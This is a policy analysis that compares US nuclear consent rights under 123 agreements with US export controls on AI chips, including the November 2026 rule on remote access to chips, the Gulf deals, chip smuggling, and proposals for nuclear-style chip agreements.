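**Stopping exports** is the most likely penalty for reprocessing or moving material without approval. Kerr and Nikitin list triggers that include a material breach of a 123 agreement, breaking IAEA safeguards, and helping another country without nuclear weapons to get them. The penalty applies only after the President determines that a breach has occurred, so a President who wants to protect an ally can avoid it by making no determination, without having to use the waiver power.

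The United States has apparently never **demanded return** under these clauses. Officials from all three agencies told GAO in 2011 that it had never exercised the right. This is little evidence about its willingness to do so, because the conditions for using the right are so narrow, and no partner seems to have met them since 2011. The US demands on Taiwan in 1977 relied on political pressure and came a year before Congress made the clause compulsory.

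If the United States demanded material back, it would also need somewhere to put it. The Energy Department told GAO that 12,400 of the 17,500 kilograms of exported highly enriched uranium were not eligible for return, mostly because they were in types of fuel that the United States had no approved way to dispose of. By 2011 the department had brought back more than 1,240 kilograms from 24 countries and territories, but only by agreement. One country had refused the department's help with security for nine years before all its highly enriched uranium was removed.

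Once the United States ends cooperation with a country and stops supplying it, it can no longer threaten to do so, and it has much less to offer in exchange for that country's compliance with the controls that stay in force.

### Do the rights still work when customers can buy elsewhere?

The main objection to relying on consent rights is that all of these penalties except return depend on the partner wanting American supplies. The United States could safely assume this in the early 1970s, when it enriched nearly all the uranium for reactors outside the communist countries and American companies sold well over half of the reactors exported there.

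It is much less safe now. The last large American-owned enrichment plant closed in 2013. The main plant left in the United States belongs to Urenco, a European company, and has only about 7 or 8 percent of the world's enrichment capacity. A 2010 GAO review found that the US share of world exports of reactors and their parts fell from 11 percent in 1994 to 7 percent in 2008, and that its share of uranium exports fell from 29 percent to 10 percent. Of the 52 reactors begun worldwide between 2017 and 2024, 48 used Chinese or Russian designs and none used an American design.

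A sanction can fail if another country replaces the supply, as happened with India. The United States stopped fuelling the Tarapur power station because India would not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. France took over the supply in 1982, and India continued to keep some facilities outside safeguards.

Market share is only part of the explanation. Taiwan and South Korea found European companies willing to discuss reprocessing plants even when American dominance was near its height. The United States succeeded in South Korea partly because France and Canada cooperated. A country with a large market share has something to withhold, but it still needs the few others that can sell the most sensitive technology to withhold it too.

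#### The long life of old obligations

Defenders of consent rights can reply that the rights last much longer than the sales that created them, so a partner does not escape the conditions by changing suppliers. Taiwan, for example, shut its last operating reactor in 2025 but still needs US consent to reprocess its spent fuel.

The United States can also have a say over reactors that other countries sell if they use American technology. The Emirates bought its four power reactors from South Korea, but they contain American parts and their design derives from an American one. The project therefore needed American approvals, which helps explain why the Emirates accepted such strict terms from a country that was not its main supplier. Kerr and Nikitin describe a separate rule, Part 810, under which the Energy Department must authorise transfers of American reactor designs and know-how, even where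 no 123 agreement is needed.

This reply is right about the law, but the legal right can last longer than the leverage. GAO found that agencies had used pending exports to get access to foreign sites. In two cases since 2000, a partner applied for American highly enriched uranium and an American team then visited the site. Nuclear Regulatory Commission officials also told GAO that some countries had paid for major security improvements to meet the conditions for an export licence. These countries acted when they wanted something new from the United States. A partner that holds only old American fuel and buys its new fuel from Russia would have less reason to do the same.

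Old obligations also don't cover reactors that new customers buy from other countries. Bangladesh and Egypt both had nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States in 2011, but neither is on Kerr and Nikitin's list for September 2026. Both have bought large Russian power reactors. Unless American fuel or equipment goes into those reactors, the United States will have no consent rights over the plutonium they produce.

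## What control does the United States keep over AI chips after export?

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company bought 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024. The chips were made in Taiwan and may never have passed through the United States, but US law still governs what the company does with them. The company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to resell them to a buyer in Vietnam, or to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia. Since 19 November 2026 it has also needed one to start renting most of them to a Chinese customer. Unlike a nuclear consent right, which depends on another government's promise, these rules apply directly to companies that handle American technology, so the Malaysian government did not have to agree to them.

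### How US law follows a chip abroad

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department regulate exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of end user or end use within one foreign country. Putting a chip to a new end use counts as an in-country transfer even if the chip never moves.

Under the foreign direct product rule, these powers extend to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Most AI chips are made outside the United States, but nearly every factory that can make advanced chips uses American machines and design software, so the rule covers almost all of these chips. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), the Biden administration extended the rule in January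 2025 to advanced chips made anywhere in the world with such technology, software or equipment. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept this worldwide reach.

Whether a sale subject to US law needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination and the companies involved. The main controls date from October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. They measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's peak operations per second in trillions multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The strictest category starts at 4,800 TPP, or lower for chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area. An H100 has about 15,800 TPP.

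Until November 2026, a seller needed a licence to send these chips to China and several dozen other countries on the department's lists, which included Saudi Arabia and Vietnam but not Malaysia or Singapore. It also needed a licence to supply any company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even at an office or data center elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the bureau confirmed this second requirement in May 2026 because its retreat from a broader Biden-era rule had left the requirement unclear. The same guidance did not require genuine data center operators to stop using chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

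When the bureau issues a licence, it can name the buyer and end users, limit the quantity and permitted use, and require security measures or regular reports. These conditions still apply after delivery. But a chip that needed no licence when it was sold is subject only to the general rules. This is true of the Malaysian company's H100s and of most of the AI chips in Southeast Asia, Europe and Japan.

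A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. American prosecutors may have trouble reaching a foreign director who never visits the United States, so the more practical penalty is often to put the company on a list of firms that cannot buy American technology without a licence. As with nuclear fuel, this penalty matters most to a buyer that wants more chips.

Some governments help voluntarily. Since July 2025, for example, Malaysia has required companies to give 30 days' notice before they export or tranship American AI chips. Malaysia can change this law without breaking any agreement about the chips.

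### Why renting used to be outside the rules

A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could legally rent one in another country and use it remotely. In 2009 the Commerce Department issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

That reasoning made sense when the worry was someone physically obtaining a machine. It works badly for AI, because a company training a model needs computing power and has little reason to care where the chips are. In May 2025 the department made a limited exception, warning that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that its chips would train models for Chinese companies and that those models were for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial training remained legal,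 and a supplier would rarely know that a customer had a military purpose.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls the chips in data centers that provide computing services, but does not make the services themselves an export. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give a significant amount of computing power to a company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of these places. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, including when the customer rents through an intermediary.

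"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is very likely, so a seller cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate who owns or controls their customers.

The rule took effect on the day the department published it, with public comments due by 19 January 2027. Shipments already in transit could continue for about another month. The rule is a Commerce Department rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The rule's text refers to "Super Intelligence" semiconductors, following an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

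The bureau will consider applications case by case, whereas it normally presumes that it will refuse applications to sell the most powerful chips to Chinese companies. On paper, a data center in Malaysia therefore has a better chance of getting permission to rent Nvidia's newer chips to a Chinese company than that company has of buying them. The bureau could still refuse almost every application.

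#### How much computing power is "significant"?

The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP. To convert it into chips, take Nvidia's figure for the H100 of about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

chips needed = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

An older rule implies almost the same TPP per chip. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) equates that rule's limit of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 chips, or about 15,800 TPP each.

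| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 760 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 to 200,000 | 61 to 86 |

The figures for the B200 and Rubin are calculated from Nvidia's published peak speeds. Rubin's figure is a range because its peak speed differs between training a model and running one. Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, so a single rack could come close to the threshold or pass it. Because the threshold is a fixed amount of TPP, it will cover smaller installations as chips improve.

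The limit is low compared with what leading companies use, but not trivial. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same computing speed but slower connections. 760 chips would need about five months to do the same training, and far longer to train a leading model of 2026. The rule therefore leaves room for research and modest services but in effect requires a licence for large training runs.

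Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting one large system across several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites connected so that they run as one system, with pooled resources, shared work and copies of the same data. A company with ordinary network connections between its sites may find it hard to tell whether those sites count as linked, and Morrison Foerster identifies this as a point for public comment.

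US controls normally exempt a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. The rule also removes this exemption for these data centers, so the controls still apply when someone builds the chips into a foreign-made server.

#### Later changes of use

If the data center starts providing a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company after the chips arrive, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence, even if the current owner had nothing to do with the original sale. So the Malaysian company would need a licence to rent 800 of its H100s to a Chinese AI company, even though it bought them without one two years before the rule existed.

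This is the closest US chip law comes to a nuclear consent right. But a refusal would be hard to enforce, because the chips are already in Malaysia and the company can change customers without sending anything through customs.

Chinese companies may rent unlimited computing power for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show each user. The bureau exempts these systems because it thinks they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption protects a large ordinary business, but it may be difficult to police because the same chips can also train language models. An inspector would need to see the data center's records to tell which use the chips were put to.

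#### Services that already existed

Data centers already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

Under the rule, these operators could lose future supplies, but the rule does not clearly treat their existing service as a violation. This may be because an operator that keeps the same chips and the same customer makes no new transfer for US law to regulate. Morrison Foerster describes the bureau's statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements as "significant but contestable", so a court might have to settle the matter. In the meantime, an operator has a strong reason to comply if it plans to buy next year's chips, but less reason if it is satisfied with the equipment it has.

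Early signs suggest that companies are taking the rule seriously. Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia had told customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. By 5 December the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of the delayed business may resume once operators obtain licences. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese companies may train models at home and use foreign data centers mainly to run them.

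#### Five more countries and the American exclusion

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. The bureau says these countries have a higher than normal risk of diversion, the unauthorised movement of chips to another user or country. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

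Companies based in the United States, and foreign companies with an American ultimate parent, do not need this licence if the seller files the required reports. Microsoft can therefore equip its own data center in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor buying the same chips needs one. The exclusion covers only the requirement for the five countries, so the worldwide rule on data centers would still apply if Microsoft's data center provided more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese company.

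The bureau also promises to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. This puts some pressure on governments, but it doesn't commit them to inspect anything or report what they find.

#### The end of the diffusion rule

The November rule formally removed most of the "AI diffusion rule" that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies and limits on how many chips most other countries could import. It also covered the weights (the learned numerical values) of some unpublished AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

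The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. In July 2026, the bureau relied on this unenforced text to keep its licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

The diffusion rule's terms for large approved cloud companies came closer to regulating the relocation of chips than any rule now in force. An approved operator would have had to give the bureau 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, according to the August 2026 text on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints trade regulations. Operators based in the United States or a close ally would also have faced a limit on how much of their computing power they could place outside that group. The November rule appears to have removed both conditions, which the bureau had never enforced.

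### What buyers in the Gulf accepted

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Either purchase would be more than a hundred times the November 2026 threshold. The department said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. US law keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders know even less about these conditions than about nuclear retransfers, for which the Energy Department publishes a short notice.

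The Emirates has since obtained much better terms. A July 2026 rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), removes the licence requirement for advanced chips sent to the country's government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Everyone else in the country still needs a licence, and the exemption applies only when the final recipient and all the end users are on the approved list.

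G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define this phrase. It might mean registering in the United States, moving their headquarters there or selling a controlling stake to Americans, and these would give Washington very different amounts of control.

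Approved companies still need a licence to transfer the chips to a Chinese company, and the November rule restricts renting the chips to one. The bureau also keeps an export control officer in the Emirates. According to Morgan Lewis, some Emirati companies had already set up physical security, cybersecurity and anti-diversion systems to satisfy earlier licences. The firm expects the United States to ask other companies in the region for similar measures.

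Unlike most chip buyers, the Emirates also has a government framework with the United States, signed in May 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) mentions Emirati commitments to prevent diversion and to make matching investments in American data centers. It also gives the Emirates' support in the war with Iran as a reason for the better terms. Saudi Arabia did not receive the same status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). The Saudi company Humain therefore still depends on licences. In nuclear trade, by contrast, the Emirates accepted stricter terms than Saudi Arabia got.

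### What the licences for China require

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) changed its licensing policy to consider applications case by case for chips with less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory.

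These limits closely match the specifications of particular products. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 TPP and 6,000 gigabytes per second, is only just inside both limits. The B200 is far outside them. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that more powerful chips still face a presumption of denial in most circumstances, and that the new policy covers only exports from the United States. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through American territory to qualify for the new policy.

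The published conditions include:

- **A limit on volume.** A supplier may send China no more than half as much of a given chip as it has sold for use in the United States.
- **Independent testing.** An outside laboratory must check the chips before they leave, to confirm that their performance is within the limits.
- **Customer screening.** The Chinese buyer must have procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access.

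ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) warns applicants that the information they must certify will be costly to collect and that certifying it carries legal risk.

Officials can check the volume and the test results before the chips leave, but only customer screening has to work after export, and it depends largely on the buyer. American officials can inspect a site in China only if the Chinese government cooperates, and it objects to these controls. For sales to China, the most reliable protection is deciding which chips to sell and how many.

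### Can anyone check?

The bureau's enforcement staff is small for a worldwide system. The bureau has had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and each year it carries out somewhat more than a thousand checks on foreign end users of goods ranging from aircraft parts to chemicals. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found in June 2025 that one officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Four of the five countries in the November rule are in that region. Congress has since increased the bureau's budget, but new officers take time to recruit and post abroad.

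An inspector who visits a building can check whether it holds the right number of chips and whether their serial numbers match, but learns much less about who is using them. To determine that, the inspector needs customer contracts, payment records and activity logs, and then has to find out who owns the customers. US law can require companies to keep records, but an American official has no general right to enter a private building in another country.

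#### How many chips have escaped?

The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took somewhere between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The width of the range shows how little anyone outside the trade knew. AIAIAI.FYI reports a much larger total from SemiAnalysis, which found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly a million of them:

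1,500,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 1.07 million chips

Newer chips use more power, so the actual number could be well below a million. The first estimate covers a single year and the second appears to be a running total, so both could be right if diversion continued or grew after 2024. SemiAnalysis's figure is more recent, but its reliability is hard to judge without knowing how it was calculated.

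Prosecutors have caught only a small part of this trade. In one of the larger American cases, announced in December 2025, a Texas company pleaded guilty over at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that it had exported or tried to export. At about $30,000 each, that is around 5,000 chips, less than 4 percent of the think tank's middle estimate for 2024.

#### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows why it matters whether chips have moved or only have a foreign user. The company grew out of a Chinese gaming business and bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products within a few years. By October 2025, American officials were examining whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the export rules, and Singapore's police were also investigating it. Nvidia replied that its own inspections had found no sign of diverted chips.

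Nvidia's answer concerns the location of the hardware and would not show how much of the computing power went to Chinese customers. Providing them with computing power was generally legal at the time. From November 2026, doing so above the threshold would need a licence, even if every chip was where it was supposed to be.

The affair has since become more serious for Nvidia. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The Information has separately linked Megaspeed's Alice Huang to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. Neither an investigation nor a press report establishes that anyone broke the law.

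Nvidia also imposed its own restriction shortly before the November rule, reportedly telling foreign cloud companies that at least 51 percent of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A supplier with a long queue of customers can enforce such a condition quickly by refusing the next order. But revenue share is a poor measure of how much computing power Chinese companies receive. A large provider could earn only a tenth of its revenue from them and still give them far more than 12,000,000 TPP.

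#### Chips that report their location

Location verification would let a supplier or regulator check from a distance where a chip is. One method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back:

maximum distance = 200 kilometres × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

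If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it can be no more than about 400 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. A late response does not prove that someone has moved the chip, because a slow network can make it seem farther away than it is. For this check to work, the chip has to identify itself in a way that another device cannot imitate.

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could estimate a chip's location in this way. Customers choose whether to install it. The software can help honest data center operators keep track of their equipment, but a company that intends to divert chips has no reason to install it.

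The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location verification for controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell the government if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or user. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification too, but neither chamber had passed the bill by the end of that year. The bureau's November 2026 rule relies on companies to investigate their customers, and location verification is not among its main changes.

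A compulsory system would make physical diversion much easier to notice and would not require thousands of site visits. It would not help much with the main problem the November rule addresses, because a chip in Malaysia reports the same location whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

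## Could nuclear-style consent rights work for AI chips?

US law already requires a licence for many resales of AI chips and for large rentals to Chinese companies. But most foreign governments have not promised the United States that they will enforce these requirements or admit inspectors. A nuclear-style agreement would include that promise. It could work fairly well for resale, because inspectors can count chips. It would work less well for rentals, because the chips stay in place and only the user changes. It could do very little about an AI model already trained and copied abroad.

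### Proposals that come close

Nobody appears to have published a plan for a chip agreement modelled on Section 123, although nuclear comparisons are common in writing about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from the nuclear field. One of the four areas these works cover is international institutions and agreements, which would include a supplier's consent rights. But the chip proposals in that area mostly borrow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA.

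O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes that member countries regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits and keep chips and cloud computing from non-members. O'Keefe argues that the power to cut off chips would support these rules, much as control of highly enriched uranium supports nuclear rules. The United States and its allies have this power because they contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. A member that broke the rules could lose future supplies, but nobody would need approval for a particular resale or rental.

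*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" and an international AI agency to monitor it. The agreement is modeled on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries that lack IAEA safeguards. Like a 123 agreement, the Secure Chips Agreement would make inspection a condition of sale, but it does not include a right to consent to later uses.

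A much stricter draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to find these chips and bring them together. The treaty's threshold is nearly fifty times lower than that of the US rule of November 2026, which starts at about 760 H100s. The treaty would also apply to American chips inside the United States, which a supplier's consent right would not.

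#### Deals between governments

Some writers on US policy want bilateral arrangements, which are closer to the 123 system. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended tailored partnerships with governments including Brazil's and India's, and security measures for Gulf data centers. Less than a year and a half later, the Commerce Department put Brazil on its list of five countries with a higher than normal risk of diversion. The New Lines Institute (2026) proposed a framework with several levels of chip security for the Emirates.

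*U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for formal oversight and a single framework that can grow, instead of separate deals. This would fix a weakness in the Gulf deals. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* points out that nobody outside government knows what penalties the United States could impose if a Gulf partner broke the terms of its deal. The equivalent terms in a 123 agreement are public.

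The Commerce Department drafted similar controls for AI chips in early 2026 and then dropped them. Freifeld of Reuters reported that foreign firms wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed government-to-government assurances. For 200,000 or more, the draft considered requiring security guarantees or investment in American data centers. According to a press report copied on the technology forum SemiWiki, companies building mid-sized clusters might also have had to allow American site visits. Together with the existing licence rules for resale, these assurances would have come close to a 123 agreement.

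The department withdrew the draft on 13 March (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026), and an official described the discussions as preliminary. Officials still apply some of the same ideas in individual deals. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that many of the security and customer-screening terms in the abandoned diffusion rule have survived this way.

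#### The case against the nuclear model

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison. They argue that AI has far more ordinary uses than nuclear technology and that its military value rises gradually, whereas a country either has a nuclear bomb or doesn't. They mainly argue that nuclear controls work like an export cartel, which must control something buyers can't get elsewhere. They think chips fit poorly because smugglers already move them, Chinese companies may learn to make comparable ones, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. They would rather build on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

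This is a good argument against expecting chip controls to keep advanced AI from a country permanently. It is less persuasive against a right to approve what happens to a particular batch of chips, because Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can delay a country's progress. Nuclear supply is also less exclusive than their argument implies. The United States lost most of its share of the enrichment market but still has consent rights over the fuel it sold decades ago.

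A harder objection to answer is that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent, as Hatz and a co-author observe in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*. Section 131 depends on physical categories, such as separated plutonium, that officials can use to decide which requests deserve the most attention. TPP measures how much computing power a customer will get, but not what the customer will do with it. Hatz and the co-author suggest setting limits on dangerous capabilities instead, so that development continues unless tests find that a model has one.

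### How far the comparison holds

None of these works compares the two systems right by right, so the comparison below is an inference from the rules themselves.

#### Resale and chip accounts

The closest match is between retransferring nuclear material and reselling chips abroad, but the two systems have opposite defaults. Under a 123 agreement, every shipment to a third country needs US consent, and the United States can then exempt safe destinations. A chip resale needs a licence only if the destination, buyer or intended use triggers a control. A Malaysian company could sell chips to an ordinary Japanese buyer without the US government knowing.

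However, a resale can face stricter terms than the original sale. Nvidia can use the more lenient licensing policy of January 2026 to ship H200s from the United States to an approved Chinese customer, but a Malaysian company can't use it to resell identical chips it already owns to that customer. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the policy also requires confirmation that the chips are not for military or weapons use. This confirmation resembles the peaceful-use guarantee in a 123 agreement, except that it doesn't come from a government.

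Chips are easier to account for than uranium. An enrichment plant mixes uranium from many suppliers, so accountants have to divide the obligations by formula. A chip has a serial number and remains the same chip until somebody scraps it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments start tracking chips now, because existing chips lack sophisticated built-in ways to locate them. It proposes requiring large computing providers to report where their data centers are, and suggests inspections to check the reports. This register should be much easier to compile than the inventory of American plutonium abroad, which the Energy Department had still not finished in 2017.

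Serial numbers don't record who uses a chip, though. A cloud operator can move a customer's work between chips in seconds, so computing power inside a data center is about as interchangeable as uranium in an enrichment plant. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese companies from the rest. An operator that also owned Chinese-made chips could serve its Chinese customers with those and everyone else with American ones. That would satisfy the rule but free American chips for other work, much as a utility can assign its American obligations to the spent fuel it plans to store.

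#### A change of user

Reprocessing is the step that nuclear suppliers most want to control, and the nearest equivalent for chips is a change of user or use. Reprocessing needs a heavily shielded plant that takes years to build, and its product is clearly more dangerous than the material that went in. By contrast, a data center administrator can give a new customer access in minutes without changing how the building looks, and the customer's use may be harmless.

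A consent right is useful only if the supplier has some chance of noticing when someone acts without asking. Satellites and inspectors can look for a reprocessing plant, but the evidence for chips is mostly in records that belong to the company that might be breaking the rules.

#### Plutonium and trained models

The comparison is weakest for what the chips produce. A clause like the one that extends US consent rights to plutonium could cover any AI model trained on US chips, but it would be hard to apply because a model can't be divided the way plutonium can. The British agreement, for example, can put a quarter of a reactor's plutonium under US conditions.

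A model is also easy to copy. Suppose one has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, so that the file contains 8 trillion bits. Over a connection carrying 10 billion bits per second:

copying time = 8,000 billion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 800 seconds

The developer could send a copy of the model to another country in under 15 minutes and keep the original, whereas plutonium can't be copied, and moving 200 kilograms of it takes ships and guards.

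This difference matters most because it removes the last chance to correct a mistake. The United States could demand its chips back but not every copy of the model trained on them, so American officials would have to use their consent right before training started. O'Keefe raises a related worry, that a country could leave an agreement and keep both the computing power and the models it had received. American officials also have less authority over trained models than they once planned, because the November rule removed the diffusion rule's export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

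#### How much warning?

Timely warning can be estimated for chips with the same subtraction as for plutonium:

warning = time needed to train the model − time taken to discover the training

The table compares training DeepSeek's V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours, with a much larger job of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for model weights. It assumes that the work divides evenly between chips and, for the larger job, that each chip averages 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second.

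| Training job | 1,000 H200s | 20,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| As large as DeepSeek V3 | 116 days | 6 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 8 years | 146 days |

If inspectors checked customer records every 30 days, they would discover the smaller job on 1,000 chips at least 86 days before it finished. On 20,000 chips, the job could finish 24 days before they noticed. They would discover the larger job almost four months before it finished, even if it used the full campus.

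These results are more encouraging than those for separated plutonium, but they assume honest records and a customer who trains a model from scratch. A customer could do most of the training elsewhere and rent the chips only to finish. Someone using an existing model to plan a cyberattack might need only a few hours. Newer chips also reduce every figure in the table, whereas the time needed to turn plutonium into a bomb has changed much less.

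#### Inspectors

No agency inspects AI chips the way the IAEA inspects nuclear material, so American officials would have to inspect foreign data centers themselves or rely on the partner government. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic that governments could eventually make chip inspections no harder than nuclear inspections that have worked. But they would first need affordable ways to check, without exposing secrets, how people have used a chip. O'Keefe warns that nuclear inspection took decades to develop.

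Inspection would also benefit most from a government's promise. Malaysia could admit American inspectors to a private data center and require the owner to open its records.

#### A few years instead of decades

A 123 agreement has to last a long time because plutonium does. Data center owners, by contrast, usually write off their chips over about five or six years, and many want faster ones before then. This helps the supplier in one respect, because a cloud company that loses access to new chips falls behind within a few years. The threat to stop supply therefore stays useful for as long as American chips are the best available.

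Slow procedures are also a problem because chips have short lives. A 105-day review would use up nearly 6 percent of a five-year life. Thirty years of advance consent, as Japan received, would cover about six generations of hardware that officials could not foresee when they signed.

### Two requests from one campus

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a campus with 20,000 H200s. That is a large campus, but the world's largest AI data center had around 200,000 H100s in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The company wants to sell 2,000 of its chips to a cloud provider in Vietnam and rent 1,000 to a firm in Singapore whose parent company is in Shanghai.

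#### Under the present US rule

The company needs a licence for the sale because Vietnam is one of the countries subject to the strictest chip controls. If the buyer were an ordinary company in Japan, it probably wouldn't need one. Either way, the Malaysian government has no formal role in the American decision.

The rental needs a licence too, because of the Shanghai parent:

computing power rented = 1,000 chips × 15,800 TPP = 15.8 million TPP

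This is above the limit of 12 million. The Commerce Department would consider the application case by case, consulting the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Its regulations give it 90 days to decide the application or refer it to the President, but officials can stop the clock while they wait for information.

The company could avoid asking for permission by renting out only 750 chips. This might not work if it already has Chinese customers, because Morrison Foerster describes the limit as an aggregate, which suggests that all Chinese customers' use counts towards it. If the firm in Singapore wanted the chips only to recommend products to shoppers, the company could rent out any number of them without a licence.

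To enforce a refusal, the United States would depend on informants, a site visit the company allowed, or the company's fear of losing its next order from Nvidia.

#### Under a Section 131-style review

Now suppose Malaysia has signed a chip agreement modelled on Section 123 and promised to prevent resale or a sensitive change of use without American consent. The company would file a form like the MB-10, listing the 2,000 serial numbers, the buyer, the address and the intended use. The Commerce Department would take the Energy Department's role, and the State Department would have to concur.

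The sale would follow the ordinary procedure, which would take about 65 days on the 1978 timetable if nobody asked for a proliferation assessment. The chips would then come under Vietnam's agreement instead of Malaysia's. If Vietnam had no agreement, officials could refuse the sale or ask for special promises, as they did with Spain.

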